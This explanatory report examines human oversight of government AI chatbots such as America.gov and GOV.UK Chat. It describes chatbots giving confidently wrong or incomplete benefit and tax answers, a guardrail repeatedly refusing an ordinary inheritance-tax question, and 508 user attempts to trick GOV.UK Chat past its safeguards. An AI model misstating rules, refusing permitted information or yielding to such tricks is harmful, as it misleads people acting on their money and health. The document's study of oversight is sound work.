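# Human oversight of AI in public services when the end user is the only person in the loop

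## What human oversight means and what changes when AI goes straight to the public

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people supervise an AI system and can change what it does or what follows from its output. Many laws and guidelines on AI in government rely on this oversight. In the familiar arrangement, software produces a score, a recommendation or a draft, and a caseworker, judge or doctor reads it before it affects anyone. Governments have also begun to offer chatbots, programs that answer typed questions in ordinary language, directly to the public. Nobody else reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, and the user may act on it within minutes.

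Céline Gounder, a doctor, put 37 health questions to America.gov, the US federal government's new chatbot, and recounts the test in CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. One answer concerned the price of insulin under Part D, the prescription branch of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. It read that "most Part D plans cap insulin at $35 for a month's supply", with a note in brackets that limited this to "participating plans" and advised checking the formulary, a plan's list of the drugs it covers. That describes a voluntary pilot from 2021, but in 2022 Congress extended the $35 cap to every Part D plan. A retired woman who uses insulin and doesn't know about the change might get this answer, search her formulary for a sign that her plan participates, and find none. At the next enrolment she might then switch to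 a more expensive plan that advertises the cap, and pay extra for something she already had.

Suppose instead that she had called a benefits adviser, who typed the same question into the same tool and read the answer first. An adviser who knows Medicare well would notice that the words "participating plans" looked out of date, and would tell the caller only that her plan must charge $35 or less. The adviser might also have missed the error and read the answer out unchanged, but someone with a working knowledge of the rules would have had a chance to stop it.

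Governments are increasingly offering AI to the public without an adviser in between. Britain has GOV.UK Chat, and on 29 September 2026 the Trump administration launched America.gov, with a search bar that invites people to ask about anything from campsites to replacement Social Security cards. The site brings together information from roughly 29,000 government websites, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*, and runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, lists benefits, eligibility, forms, fees and deadlines among the subjects it can handle. The site only provides information for now, but Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* reports that the government plans to let people enrol in Medicare or apply for a passport through it next year.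 People would then be able to get an answer and act on it in the same place. The executive order behind the site applies to public-facing federal services with more than 100,000 users a year, according to The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*.

According to the site's FAQ page, the answers rest on published government sources, "and you can review those sources yourself". Cameron, in *Trump launches government chatbot that contradicts some of his claims*, quotes this line from a passage about political neutrality, so the FAQ's writers may not have been thinking of mistaken benefit advice. Still, it describes the check a user can make while reading, which is to open the source and compare it with the answer. How much this protects users depends on what they can recognise once they open the source.

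### One answer or the whole service

People can oversee an AI service at two levels. Case-level oversight is a human check of one particular output before anyone acts on it, such as the adviser's glance at the insulin answer. System-level oversight is human control of the whole service by testing, monitoring or correcting it, restricting what it may answer, or withdrawing it. System-level oversight is mainly the responsibility of the deployer, the body that puts the system into use under its own authority. For America.gov, the deployer is the General Services Administration, which runs the site, together with the White House budget office.

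Another of Gounder's questions shows why one level cannot replace the other. In December 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, dropped its recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B shot. In March 2026 a federal judge paused the change and restored the recommendation; the government has appealed. Gounder asked America.gov about the shot in three ways, and each answer favoured the December fact sheets and left out the court order. When she asked how the chatbot chooses between conflicting pages, it replied that it puts the agency running the programme first, then "the most recent official source". A chatbot's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but this one fits the error, because the newest page described the change that the court had paused.

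At best, a parent can reject that answer for her own child. Every other parent who asks will receive it until someone at the deployer changes the page or how the system ranks pages. Rewording the question did not help her, and the check that the FAQ page mentions would not have helped much, since the fact sheets behind the answer presumably carry the same paused advice.

System-level control can also change answers for everyone without any user knowing. On its first day, America.gov answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election with the findings of federal assessments. A day later, it answered the same question by refusing to discuss past elections. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* reported that it was unclear whether the administration had adjusted the settings. Someone who first asked on the second day had no sign that the answer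 had changed.

### Accuracy and appropriateness

*GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* warns of "inaccurate or inappropriate answers", which are separate problems. An accurate answer agrees with the rules or facts and leaves out nothing material. The insulin answer was inaccurate about both the law and the pilot. It said "most" Part D plans had joined the pilot, but only about 38% had, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Appropriateness is whether an answer fits the person's circumstances, and whether AI should have handled the question at all.

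Suppose someone corrects the insulin answer to read "every Medicare Part D plan caps insulin at $35 a month", and a man of 58 receives it when he asks whether there is a limit on what he pays for insulin. The statement is true, but he is insured through his employer, so the Medicare cap does not apply to him, and he goes to the pharmacy with only $35. If he had also said that he was halving his doses until payday, even a correct statement of the price rules for his own insurance would have been the wrong response, because he would have needed a pharmacist or a doctor that day.

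Opening the source is a far better way to check whether an answer is accurate than whether it fits the user's situation. He could click through to the Medicare page and find that it matched the answer exactly, but he would have to know for himself whether the page applied to him. The chatbot can help only with what he types, and America.gov's privacy notice reminds users to "share only what's needed". That is sensible privacy advice, but it leaves the user to guess what the answer depends on.

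The system can make some of these judgements itself. When Gounder typed in chest pain and a numb left arm, the reply began by telling her to call 911. For a toddler who had swallowed blood pressure pills, it began with the number for Poison Control. Both questions contained clear signs of an emergency, but the 58-year-old man gave no such sign.

### The four conditions, applied to the end user

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a person would need in order to catch such failures. It treats the purpose of oversight as chiefly to reduce risk, and defines a person's oversight of a system as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each of these comes in degrees, and "effective" means effective enough for the setting. The definition was written with people assigned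 to oversee high-risk systems in mind, but the paper notes that it is broad enough for other roles, and it applies to the end user with little difficulty.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the risk. For a tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and forward problems to the provider. The end user of an information service can easily disregard an answer that has no effect until she acts on it. But if she reads that she does not qualify for a benefit and so never applies, the answer affects her without any step at which she might have stopped. Sterz and colleagues also distinguish pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work, from options that are real but unattractive, which probably include a long wait for a telephone adviser. If the chatbot is the only practical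 way to get an answer, she has little freedom to ignore it, and people seem to notice when they have little choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on oversight that involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The end user's power is also limited to her own affairs, so she cannot correct the answer that the next person gets.

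Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to reduce the risk: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she could do about it and what would follow. The end user is weakest here because people mostly ask questions whose answers they do not know. Sterz and colleagues say domain expertise helps, giving the example of physicians, who recognise a system's wrong diagnoses better when they know the disease well. The woman in the first example may know a great deal about insulin, but the error was about an Act of Congress.

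Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, including staying focused on the task. They give sleep deprivation, intoxication and work so dull that the mind wanders as examples of what can take it away. They also list exhaustion and time pressure among the things that undermine oversight, and people who turn to a government website about money or illness are often tired, worried or close to a deadline.

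Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. It leads people to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence in front of them. It is one cause of overreliance, which means acting on a wrong output that one should have rejected. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to focus attention elsewhere when a system is usually right, and that this becomes a habit if nothing bad happens for a while. A user who has had ten good answers about passport forms has some reason to trust the eleventh, on survivor benefits, but no good way of telling that it comes from a weaker part of the system.

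Fitting intentions are the condition the end user meets best. She wants the right answer because her own money or health is at stake. But Sterz and colleagues describe a conflict that arises in the workplace when the person who oversees a tool also uses it to make her own decisions, and every end user is in that position. Someone who hopes to hear that she qualifies may check a "yes" less carefully than a disinterested reader would. The end user also has no duty to strangers, so if she spots a mistake and avoids it, she may well tell nobody.

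An employer can fix many of these weaknesses. Sterz and colleagues set out sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, including training, job design and accountability. A later study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), draws on their conditions to recommend oversight work that is stimulating, gives autonomy and lets people see their contribution as meaningful. A deployer cannot do this for a member of the public who consults a chatbot twice a year, but it can change the screen to show the passage an answer is based on, ask about the user's circumstances before answering, or display a telephone number beside the text.

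Sterz and colleagues also say that the first three conditions of the definition together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On their account, an end user who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error in an answer is not an effective overseer of that answer, nor is she morally responsible for letting the error through. They warn against applying this directly to law, where definitions of responsibility vary.

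### The case for trusting the user

A defender of the direct arrangement can say that this underrates the user. She knows her own circumstances better than any official will, while an adviser has to learn them in a short conversation and may get them wrong or never ask. She also has the most at stake, which ought to make her the most careful reader of the answer, and she has no quota, no other cases waiting and no prejudice against the claimant. Sterz and colleagues record the hope that people are better than machines at judging unusual cases, and the user is the person closest to her own case.

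A claimant will probably notice if an answer wrongly assumes that she is married or sends her to an office that closed last year, and an adviser might not. But she may not know which of her circumstances matter under the rules, and an adviser's skill lies largely in knowing what to ask. For example, she may know exactly how many hours she worked in March and have no idea that the month matters. If an answer omits a condition she has never heard of, it will look complete to her.

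The insulin answer supplied a false condition, which is worse than omitting a true one. The woman tried to find out whether her plan participated, which no longer mattered in law. She was diligent and well motivated, and she knew the name of her plan, but she was looking for the wrong information. When the stakes are high, people try harder, and a worried person may check a second source. That is valuable, but she still may not know which source is current.

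The objection therefore holds when the mismatch involves something the user can see is relevant, but it is weaker when what is relevant depends on the rule. Benefit rules often involve the second kind of case, which is one reason people ask about them.

### Trained overseers who miss errors

Trained staff may also struggle to oversee algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, a mixture of laws, bills, official guidance and material on two controversial risk assessment tools in the United States. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, fourteen require human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depend on people being able to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Green concludes from the research up to then that people, including experts,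 mostly cannot do so reliably.

Green's evidence comes from several fields. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions departed from the advice of risk assessment tools, but often to detain people whom the tool would have released, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output did not make people better at using it, and in some studies raised their trust in wrong recommendations. Automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. However, an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of its errors, and Green thinks some improvement is likely, for instance from having people make a preliminary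 judgement before they see the machine's.

These findings do not strictly imply that untrained people would do even worse. Most of Green's cases concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which the overseer cannot look up at the time. A statement about a benefit rule can be checked against the written rule, which a patient reader may be able to find. The judges' overrides also went wrong partly because of harshness and bias towards other people, and an end user has little reason to be punitive to herself. Green's survey dates from 2022, before governments offered chatbots of this kind to the public, and it covers tools that inform decisions by officials. Experiments on members of the public are needed to find out how well they catch a chatbot's errors.

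The evidence does remove the presumption that a person at the end of the process is a safeguard. If training and instructions to verify don't eliminate automation bias, a line on an FAQ page is unlikely to. Green also describes a mismatch in which governments adopt algorithms because they outperform people at some task, then ask people to judge the output, which can be harder than doing the task. Similarly, a person turns to a chatbot because it can find the rule and she can't, but she is then expected to notice when it has found the wrong one.

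Green also argues that oversight rules let agencies feel comfortable adopting poor tools and then blame the front-line worker when something goes wrong. After police in Detroit arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all faulted the investigators. Green would put the main burden on the institution that chooses the system. With a public chatbot there is no front-line worker, so the nearest person to blame is the user who took the advice.

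### How many errors a user's checking removes

A little arithmetic helps to show what the user's check is worth. Let e be the share of all answers that are wrong, c the share of those wrong answers that the user checks, and d the share of the checked wrong answers that she recognises as wrong. She catches an error only if she both checks it and recognises it, which happens for c × d of the wrong answers. The rest get through, whether because she never looked or because she looked and saw nothing amiss. The share of all answers that are wrong and still accepted, the residual error rate, is therefore:

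residual error rate = e × (1 − c × d)

If e = 0.10, c = 0.3 and d = 0.5, then 100 out of 1,000 answers are wrong. The user checks 30 of those and recognises 15 as wrong. The other 85 get through, so the user's checking reduces the error rate from 10% to a residual 8.5%. These values are illustrative and do not describe any real service. Gounder's 37 questions cannot be used to estimate e, because she chose them herself and they are not a sample of what the public asks.

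| Illustrative change | e | c | d | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.085 |
| User recognises every error she checks | 0.10 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.070 |
| User checks every wrong answer | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| System gives half as many wrong answers | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0425 |

Because the formula multiplies c by d, a low value of either limits the benefit of raising the other. Warnings and reminders mostly affect c. Knowledge affects d, and if d is close to zero, as it may be for a missing condition the user has never heard of, more checking will help little. In this example, halving e does more than perfect diligence by the user, and only the people who run the system can halve e.

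The three quantities are also linked. If automation bias works as Sterz and colleagues describe, users will scrutinize a better system less. Suppose e falls to 0.02 and c falls to 0.1 as users relax, while d stays the same. The residual error rate drops to 0.019, a large improvement, but users now catch only 5% of the errors, down from 15%.

The formula treats every error as equally serious, and it leaves out right answers that people wrongly reject, although Green cites several studies in which people discounted accurate advice. One can apply it separately to accuracy and to appropriateness, and there is no reason to expect the same d for both. It also covers only whether people recognise an error. A woman who realises that the insulin answer must be wrong still does not know what her plan may charge. To find out, she needs a better source or a hand-off, a transfer from the AI to a person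 who can deal with her case.

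## GOV.UK Chat, where the user is named as the reviewer

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British public services, such as tax, benefits, driving licences and visas. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, began developing it in 2023. It opened the chatbot to users of the GOV.UK phone app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and officially launched it on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The potential audience is far larger, since the app had 563,000 registered users in launch week, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

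The team has published a lot about how the chatbot works, how well it did in trials and what its early users believed about it. The team also names the user as the human reviewer in the official form that describes the tool.

### How a question becomes an answer

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from documents fetched for the question. The model is Claude, from the American company Anthropic. Suppose a parent types, "I earn £99,000 and I'm about to get a £1,000 rise. Will I still get Tax-Free Childcare?" The scheme tops up what working parents pay towards childcare.

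GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages. Before the user types anything, the team has removed content it considers unsuitable for a chatbot and the kinds of document likely to contain personal data. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* estimates that about 100,000 pages remain, though the launch publicity gave the figure as 80,000. Software splits these pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search can match a question to a passage that uses different words. Whenever a department publishes or changes a page, the new text goes to the search index.

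A filter first checks the parent's question for patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. She can include her salary because the filter allows earnings, according to the consumer organisation Which?. An automated safety check, called a guardrail, then blocks harmful or inappropriate questions.

The language model also classifies what she wants, as the Government Digital Service explains in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). It may treat her message as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK pages can answer, and picks a way of responding from a fixed set. "Will I still get it?" could be read as either a request for advice or a question about a rule. If the message is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask her to clarify it.

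For a question it can answer, the system fetches the passages closest in meaning and re-ranks them to put more current and relevant kinds of document first. The model receives these passages and their headings, with an instruction to answer only from them. If the passages don't contain a complete answer, the model is supposed to give a partial one. A second guardrail then uses a language model to check the draft for advice, language, tone and quality, and holds it back if it fails. Otherwise the answer appears on her phone with links to the source pages. The whole process took 10.7 seconds on average in testing.

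No one reads the answer before the user does. Giving the model official text reduces the risk of hallucination, which is false content that a language model presents as fact. But the model can only use the passages that the search finds. If the search misses a passage that would have changed the answer, the answer will be incomplete. There may also be no link to the missing page, because the chatbot links to the pages it used. A careful user could still compare the answer with every linked source and find that they agree.

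### What the official documents ask of the user

British government bodies publish transparency records, standard forms that describe the algorithmic tools they use. The record for GOV.UK Chat is dated 7 October 2025. In its "Human review" entry, where a record for a tool that helps officials would probably mention a caseworker, the Government Digital Service wrote that users can see which pages informed an answer and that it encourages them to check those pages and verify the information. Under "Required training", it described the introductory messages that new users see and added that the tool needs no specialist skills.

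The form also has a question about appeals, to which the team replied that "no decisions are made or assisted by the tool". This presumably refers to official decisions, because people in the trials said the tool's answers helped them decide what to do next. The parent with the pay rise might use her answer to decide whether to put more money into her pension. That is her own decision, so she has nothing to appeal against.

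The terms of use are blunter. "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers," the Government Digital Service tells users, who must agree to this before they start. The conditions for the app as a whole apply too. In the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* terms and conditions, it declines to guarantee that information is accurate or complete, or that it is "suitable for your individual requirements", and it tells people to get professional or specialist advice before they act on anything in the app. The user therefore has to judge both accuracy and appropriateness. (Whether such terms would protect the government from a claim is a separate legal matter.)

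The government's manual for teams that build digital services makes the team, rather than the user, responsible for accuracy. Its guidance, *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services*, requires the team to make sure that users receive accurate information, including information provided by AI. If the service includes a chatbot, the team must also make sure people understand that the answers do not come from a human and might be wrong, and that they know how to contact a human. The team should be prepared to stop using AI if necessary.

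These documents are consistent if the team is responsible for the service as a whole and the user checks each answer before acting on it. The manual's requirement for a warning implies that a chatbot will sometimes be wrong, but nothing in it suggests that a warning fulfils the duty to be accurate. If an ordinary GOV.UK page gave the wrong income limit, people would regard it as the publisher's mistake, but the terms make users responsible for noticing the same error in a chatbot answer.

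The launch publicity gave little indication that users were expected to review the answers. In *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the government promised "clear, reliable answers instantly" and said that the tool would remove the need to call helplines. One of its sample questions was "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" Answering that requires both an explanation of the benefit and an assessment of the person's eligibility, which depends on their age and income, but the team says that the chatbot does not attempt to give advice.

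On 9 June 2026, almost four weeks after the launch, the transparency record still described a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, after which the team would withdraw access. Nearly four times that many people had used the chatbot by mid-May. The team did revise its user guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), six days before the soft launch, to explain that the tool was in the app. In a heading on that page, the team still tells people to double-check the chatbot's answers.

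The terms had not changed by January 2026, but later wording may differ slightly. *The model is not the service* (2026), a commentary by Bearing & Course Advisory from after the launch, reports a warning that answers may be inaccurate, simplified or incomplete. The October terms do not contain the words "simplified" or "incomplete". The commentary also says that users must still verify information before acting on it.

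### What users believed about mistakes

The designers knew early on that users might be poor at reviewing answers. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reported that some users believed an answer could only be wrong if they had asked the question badly. Others thought answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Some thought they would be able to spot any inaccuracies.

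Each of these beliefs weakens the check. A user who blames her own phrasing will ask again, and may accept a second wrong answer because she thinks she worded the question better. Someone who trusts GOV.UK completely has no reason to open a source. A person who expects to spot errors may assume an answer is right because nothing looks odd, which is a bad way to detect omissions.

The second belief is partly reasonable. People have good reason to trust GOV.UK pages, which civil servants write and maintain, and the chatbot draws on those pages. But it is a mistake to extend that trust to text a model has just generated from them. The team found that the crown logo made the tool seem trustworthy, and that some users overestimated its accuracy because of the GOV.UK name. Partly for this reason, the team gave the chatbot a different look from the rest of the site. They also labelled it experimental.

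The designers tried warning users with a short notice on the start page and with a separate page headed "before you start", but neither worked well enough. They then moved the warning into the chat, as a series of messages timed so that a new user could read each one before the next appeared. The messages explained hallucination and the use of training data, and warned users that the tool could present wrong information confidently. The user then chose between "I understand" and "tell me more".

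After these changes, slightly fewer than 80% of participants knew that the chatbot's answers could be wrong. The figure was much lower in earlier rounds, but the team had worded the question a little differently then, which may explain some of the rise. The team also gave no sample size. About one participant in five still did not know that the answers could be wrong, although the whole arrangement depends on users knowing this and the designers had built this version of the introduction specifically to tell them.

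For the app, the designers condensed the web version's three opening messages into one and put three screens before the chat, according to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). The first screen covers what the tool is for, the second reminds people that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check answers at the source, and the third explains how the tool uses their data. The team believes the shorter text is just as clear, but it did not report a comprehension figure for the new version. Users also said the chatbot felt more capable than they had expected from government, which is slightly worrying if they are meant to doubt its answers.

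### From understanding a warning to checking an answer

The "check this answer" feature gives users a way to follow the warning. It places links to the source pages below each reply, so that people can compare the two before acting. It began as a list for the team's own use, showing which pages the system had identified as relevant. When testing started, users valued it too. Some followed the links for reassurance or more detail, and the designers concluded that the sources signalled credibility.

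This is clearly better than giving no sources, but a row of official links can make an answer look verified to someone who opens none of them.

The 80% figure measures what people understood and can't be used to estimate how many check. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people each receive a wrong answer, and 800 of them know that the chatbot makes mistakes. If 200 of those 800 open a source and half of the 200 recognise the error, 900 people still leave with the wrong answer. Better warnings might increase the number who know about mistakes without changing the number who check, because a person can accept that mistakes happen and still think this particular answer looks fine.

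The published findings do not include how often users open the links. The team probably has the data, since it analysed 4,764 user journeys in its web trial and the behaviour of all 641 people in its app trial. But counting clicks would tend to overstate how often users check answers, because the links also take people to application forms and further reading, and someone who taps one to start a claim may never compare the page with the answer. It would be more useful to know how often people opened a source after an answer that reviewers later marked as wrong, and what those people did next. The team keeps its question logs for 12 months and grades samples of them, so it seems able to measure at least the first of these.

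### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public trials the team ran. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions in a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the app. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The team attributes this to its data scientists' work and to better underlying models.

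Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers strictly, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The inaccurate answers often dealt with some parts of a question and left out others, so the one-in-ten inaccuracy rate is not the rate of invented or harmful answers. But an omission can be serious if the missing part is the condition that disqualifies the person asking.

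The chatbot also declines to answer some questions. In the web trial it sometimes gave no answer because of how a person had phrased the question, so the team changed it to ask for clarification. It now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the answers it gives, then out of 1,000 such questions about 792 get an accurate answer, 88 get an inaccurate one and 120 get none. A refusal is irritating, but the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

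By the team's own standard, this makes *e* about 0.10 in the residual error formula from the previous section. There are no published values for how often users check a wrong answer (*c*) or recognise that it is wrong when they do (*d*), so GOV.UK Chat's residual error rate is unknown, except that it can't be higher than *e*.

The sample seems adequate for the overall figure. Reviewers looked at answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app trial, and if the 90% comes from them, the sampling error is less than two percentage points either way. But an average over all topics can hide one where the answers are worse. The figure also doesn't account for the consequences of errors, since a missing detail about a driving licence counts the same as a missing tax charge.

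The user survey is based on much less data. In the app trial, 73% of respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but the team lists only 45 survey responses, so these percentages appear to represent 33 and 29 people. Satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy, because users who receive a clear, friendly but wrong answer are likely to be satisfied until they act on it.

### The staff who review the service

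The user is the only person who sees an answer before it takes effect, but other people help oversee the system. Before the team changes a component, it runs automated tests of the change against sample questions with ideal answers, partly using a language model as a judge. Content designers and subject experts from several departments read and grade real conversations. In the web trial, they scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand. Software also monitors the live service and flags possible safety or quality problems for a person to review.

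Outsiders helped with some of this. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried to break the chatbot's safeguards. During the two trials, users made 508 attempts to trick it into giving inappropriate answers, and the team reports that all of them failed. In March 2026 a government whip in the House of Lords told Parliament that the team also relies on "independent evaluation", but she did not name the evaluator (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). She named the institute and Anthropic as partners in safety testing, but Anthropic supplies the model.

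This is system-level oversight, and the rise from 76% to 90% suggests it works. It helped users more than a warning could have, because it removed more than half of the wrong answers before users had to spot them.

Reviewing conversations afterwards has two limits for the user. First, the review may come after the user has already acted on a wrong answer, and the transparency record describes no procedure for contacting that user. Second, the team cannot easily correct individual answers. The Government Digital Service acknowledges that the chatbot covers too wide a range of guidance for the team to write fixes for particular questions, and every improvement has to work across the whole service. A reviewer who finds a wrong answer about childcare may therefore have no quick way to correct that answer alone, though editing the source page might help if its wording caused the mistake.

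Users who doubt an answer can send feedback through the app, but they cannot pass their case to an official through it. Some people in the trials wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal details, and the team is working on a way to transfer users to departments' support staff.

### What outside testers found

Tax specialists began trying the chatbot as soon as it launched. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people who cannot afford an adviser, tested it in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that some answers were good. When asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant someone had to file a tax return, the chatbot gave the correct £10,000 threshold, mentioned that other factors might matter and encouraged the user to check.

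The chatbot did worse when asked whether a person who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax, the tax on the rise in value of an asset. It replied that no tax would arise. But a gift generally counts as a sale at market value for tax purposes, so the giver may owe tax despite receiving no money. A lay person would find this error difficult to catch because the wrong answer agrees with common sense.

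LITRG also posed as a pensioner on £33,000 a year and asked whether they would have to repay the winter fuel payment, which helps older people with heating bills. The answer began with "No". But the charge applies when total taxable income is above £35,000, so a pensioner with another £3,000 from savings or rent would owe the money. Further down, the answer suggested checking income against the threshold and linked to the right guidance, so whether it misleads depends on how far the person reads. Overall, LITRG found that answers on tax were less accurate than the official 90%, though it gave no percentage of its own and stressed that its sample was much smaller.

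In its tests, Which? found omissions that source links may not reveal. In an answer about tax on rental income, the chatbot correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave the deadline for registering. It did not mention that landlords must choose between this allowance and deducting their actual expenses, or that mortgage interest is not a simple deductible expense. It also left out the new digital reporting rules for landlords who earn more than £50,000. The chatbot gave a detailed answer when the tester asked about those rules directly, but a landlord who didn't know the rules existed would not have known to ask.

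Because of its limits on advice, the chatbot also refused three times to tell Which? how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate. The third time, it replied that the drafted response did not meet the content guidelines, so the second guardrail had apparently blocked it. The same guardrail let through the answers about the house and the heating payment, since an answer can get the law wrong while being polite and free of advice.

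### The £100,000 question

Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, ran the best-known test, sending the chatbot a series of tax questions that The Times published. He asked whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect his eligibility for Tax-Free Childcare. The chatbot replied that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit", as quoted in LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*.

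A parent cannot claim Tax-Free Childcare if they or their partner expect an adjusted net income "over £100,000" in the current tax year, according to GOV.UK's page *Tax-Free Childcare*. Best Start in Life's *Eligibility for Tax-Free Childcare*, on another government site, gives the same rule and adds that income from abroad counts.

But £99,000 plus £1,000 is exactly £100,000, which is not over £100,000. If Neidle's salary was his only income, and his partner was also within the limit, he would indeed have remained eligible. The conclusion may have been right, and the reason was false. (The commentary by Bearing & Course Advisory paraphrases the answer as saying that no upper limit affected him "at that level". That would be closer to the truth, but LBC prints the flat denial as a quotation.)

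A false reason is dangerous here even if the conclusion is right, because the parent's income is exactly at the £100,000 limit. The law firm Gateley explains that adjusted net income is total taxable income before personal allowances, minus certain deductions, so it can be higher or lower than salary. Taxable interest of £50 would bring the parent to £100,050 and end the whole entitlement. Gateley puts Tax-Free Childcare at up to £2,000 a year, and the same income limit applies to the free nursery hours for working parents.

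A real example appears on the forum of HMRC, the British tax authority. In *Calculating adjusted net income for tax free childcare/15 free hours*, a parent posting as harrietking23 had a salary of exactly £100,000 and employer-provided private health insurance worth £812.76 a year, which put the total at £100,812.76, over the limit. The parent also paid £146.76 a month, or £1,761.12 a year, into a pension. Contributions of this type reduce adjusted net income, so they bring the total down to about £99,050, even before counting the tax relief that the pension provider adds. Someone who had read that the scheme has no upper limit would have had no reason to do this arithmetic.

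The false reason also outlasts the question. A parent who remembers it next year, when she gets another £1,000, may not ask again.

She could notice the mistake from the answer alone only if she already knew that a limit exists. Many British parents on that sort of salary have heard of it, because the sudden loss of childcare support at £100,000 is a familiar complaint. A parent who has just moved to the country, or whose first child is due in June, may well not know about it. If she follows the link to the official page and reads from the top, she will find the limit within a few lines, in a list of reasons why people cannot claim.

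She could still miss the upper limit, because someone with a question about income would naturally look in the "Your income" section lower down the page, which gives only the minimum that parents must earn. If she goes straight there, she may conclude that the chatbot was right. The chatbot might have made the same mistake, since its software splits pages at their headings and the search could have fetched the "Your income" passage without the list above it. This is a guess, because nobody has published the passages behind the answer.

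After finding the limit, she would still have to realise that "adjusted net income" is not the same as her salary, work out her own figure for the whole tax year, and check her partner's. A better answer would have prompted her to do so: "You can claim if your adjusted net income is not over £100,000. Your new salary would put you exactly at the limit. Do you have any other taxable income, or pay into a pension?" GOV.UK Chat can ask clarifying questions, but it treated her question as complete.

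Neidle also asked whether he would have to declare the sale of two MacBooks on eBay for £1,300. The chatbot said it depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax. Neidle called this "stupid", because a MacBook is not subject to that tax. A seller who trusted the answer would look for receipts to calculate a gain that is not taxable.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the Government Digital Service's parent department, disputed that the answers were misleading and said the chatbot had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. The department is partly right about childcare, since the answer about eligibility can be defended at exactly £100,000, but telling a parent at the limit that there is no limit is much harder to defend.

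Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the team had tested the chatbot "to essentially destruction" and that it was much more accurate than "the human context". It may be more accurate than the average helpline call, but LBC's report of his remarks includes no accuracy figure for helpline staff. To find out, someone would have to ask the chatbot and the staff the same questions and record how often each asked about other income.

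## New York's and Canada's official chatbots, whose errors outsiders found

The Government Digital Service graded GOV.UK Chat's answers before launch and published the result. New York City opened its MyCity chatbot to business owners in October 2023, apparently without publishing any accuracy figure. Five months later, journalists found it telling employers and landlords that they could do things the law forbids. Canada's tax authority had offered its chatbot, Charlie, to the public for more than five years when government auditors reported that it had answered only two of their six questions accurately.

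### What the chatbot told employers and landlords

Eric Adams, then the mayor, launched the MyCity chatbot as a pilot. *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (Allen, 2024) reports that the city promised business owners "actionable and trusted information". The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages. In its announcement, the city said the chatbot could help with subjects such as complying with regulations and avoiding fines.

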